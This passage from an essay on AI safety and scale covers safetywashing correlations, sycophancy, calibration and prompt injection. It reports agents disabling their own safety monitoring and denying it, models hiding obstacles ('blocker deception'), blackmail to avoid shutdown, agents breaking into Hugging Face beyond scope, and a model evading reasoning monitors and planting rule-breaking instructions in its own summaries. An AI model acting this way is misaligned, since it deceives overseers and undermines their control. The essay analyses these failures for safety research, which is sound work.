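4. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the order is identical, and −1 means that it is reversed.

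These are some of the results:

| Property | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | +0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by an attacking model | TAP | −0.43 |
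| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues therefore argue that a safety test that correlates about as strongly with capability isn't measuring much else. They call presenting gains on such a test as safety progress "safetywashing", and found that about half of the safety tests they examined could be used this way.

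The results don't support a general rule in either direction. More capable models knew more about ethics but didn't behave more ethically in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on knowledge tests may tend to rise with capability while scores on behaviour tests may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each case. Chen and colleagues found a similar split in prompt injection, where Claude models often recognised a planted instruction and followed it anyway.

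In the Arena, the correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31. Since a lower attack success rate is safer, that is +0.31 on Ren and colleagues' scale, compared with their −0.31 for jailbreaks written by people. Neither figure is reliable enough to show that models became safer with capability between 2024 and 2026. With 26 models, the 95% interval for the jailbreak figure runs from about −0.63 to +0.08. Jailbreaks are also a different kind of attack from the injections in the Arena.

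Sometimes the choice of measure decides whether a problem appears to solve itself. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in chat models. When they measured the calibration error directly, the correlation was only 0.20. The Brier score combines two things:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty that remains even with perfect calibration.

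Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.24. Another is right 95% of the time and always reports 99% confidence. It is overconfident, but it scores a much better 0.05. A developer could cite the lower score as better calibration when the model has only become more accurate.

### Truthfulness and sycophancy

Truthfulness is the best counterexample to the claim that scale alone solves alignment problems. Lin and colleagues created TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In 2021 they found that larger models were generally less truthful, apparently because they were better at imitating the falsehoods in their training text. McKenzie and colleagues cite that work for the term "inverse scaling".

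By 2024 the trend had reversed. The correlation with capability was +0.81 for chat models and +0.70 for base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned, so most of the improvement probably didn't depend on training models to be honest. Better pretraining data could have contributed as well as size, and some models may have seen the answers, since the questions had been public for three years. Even so, a problem that once got worse with scale later improved in models without safety training.

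Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers, was still worse in more capable models in 2024. The correlation between capability and avoiding sycophancy was −0.67 for chat models and −0.66 for base models. Training on human ratings can't be the only cause, since base models don't go through it. A model that is better at predicting text may also be better at predicting which answer the user prefers. These models are now obsolete and the direction may have changed since, but training can still favor a wrong answer when the model is able to give the right one.

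By 2026, much of the concern about honesty had shifted from facts about the world to models' reports on their own work. The system card for GPT-6 Astra treats hallucinations separately from deceptive interactions with users. One of its deception tests involves a broken search tool, and a model needs no rare knowledge to say that the tool was broken.

Progress here has been less steady. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduce it, so the models can evidently report obstacles when told to. Similarly, the cheap models resisted injection once someone reminded them of the rule. In both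 cases, the models seem able to behave correctly but don't do so by default.

### Failures with no attacker

Several failures that developers reported in 2026 began with a legitimate instruction. In October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

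The instruction hierarchy offers little help with such cases, because these agents had instructions from the right people but did more than those instructions allowed. In the caterer example, the equivalent would be an assistant that ignores the limerick, summarises the email correctly, and then turns off the user's spam filter so that future emails from caterers arrive faster.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported experiments in which models from several developers would blackmail a user in some scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added four kinds of failure in leading models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. The researchers were looking for failures, so these case studies don't show that misbehaviour is becoming more common. But they do show that leading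 models still misbehaved in experiments after a year of rapid progress.

An optimist can point to the test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, where the failure rate fell from 48% to 0% with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, and its new flagship passed by September. If other alignment problems can shrink that quickly once a developer has noticed and measured them, perhaps they do behave like injection.

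I think this is the best argument for the fourth premise, but it supports only the weakest meaning of "solves itself". People noticed a serious failure, wrote a test for it and changed how they trained the next model. OpenAI's next flagship model then fell short on staying within scope, so that effort had not produced a lasting fix.

Ren and colleagues suggest that a new training technique may tie a safety property to capability, so that the property improves with each larger model from then on. Researchers could then move to another problem. The SecAlign results for Llama hint at this for prompt injection, since the training seemed to help the larger model more. If the pattern is real, scale might produce much of the later improvement, but researchers would still have to invent the technique first.

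### An easy case or a hard one?

How much injection can tell us about other problems depends on whether it is easier or harder to fix than they are.

Preventing hijacking is an easy problem in several ways. Developers can state exactly what counts as a failure, such as a payment to the wrong account, and a short program can often check for it. They can therefore generate huge numbers of practice attacks and reward the model for resisting them. Almost everyone agrees on the right answer. Victims who notice a hijacking will complain, and they want the same thing as the developer. If developers hadn't made progress under these conditions, there would be little hope of solving problems without these advantages.

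It is also hard because attackers search for the failures. They can rewrite a prompt dozens of times until the model gets it wrong, which nobody does with a question about a popular myth. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 is a nuisance in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. A floor on the failure rate would therefore matter much more here than for misconceptions.

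The comparison with other problems is necessarily rough:

| Problem | Would the user notice? | Would customers push for a fix? | Can a program check it? | Is anyone searching for failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Yes, attackers |
| Common misconceptions | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| Sycophancy | Rarely | Not always | Partly | Rarely |
| Exceeding authorisation | Often too late | Yes | In a test environment | Not usually |
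| Hidden misalignment | No | Only if they knew | Not directly | Possibly the model itself |

Users dislike it when models repeat misconceptions, and programs can check for it. Both are also true of prompt injection, but misconceptions involve no attacker, and models have improved the most on them with scale. Developers lack the same commercial pressure to fix sycophancy, which was still getting worse in 2024. Two examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest that progress on injection is a reasonable guide to progress on problems that users dislike and programs can check, and a poor guide to the rest.

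Hidden misalignment could be the worst case. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that, in some tests, the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI was testing the model's ability to evade a monitor, not its inclination to do so. But a model that was inclined to do so would be an adaptive attacker with inside knowledge of the system, and it would keep its failures hidden.

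OpenAI has also described a rare case in which a model wrote rule-breaking instructions into its own summaries. Agents on long tasks can use such summaries to continue once the earlier conversation no longer fits in their input, so the model was in effect giving itself instructions. Training it to distrust web pages and emails from strangers wouldn't obviously prevent this, because its own summaries are the text it has most reason to treat as memory.
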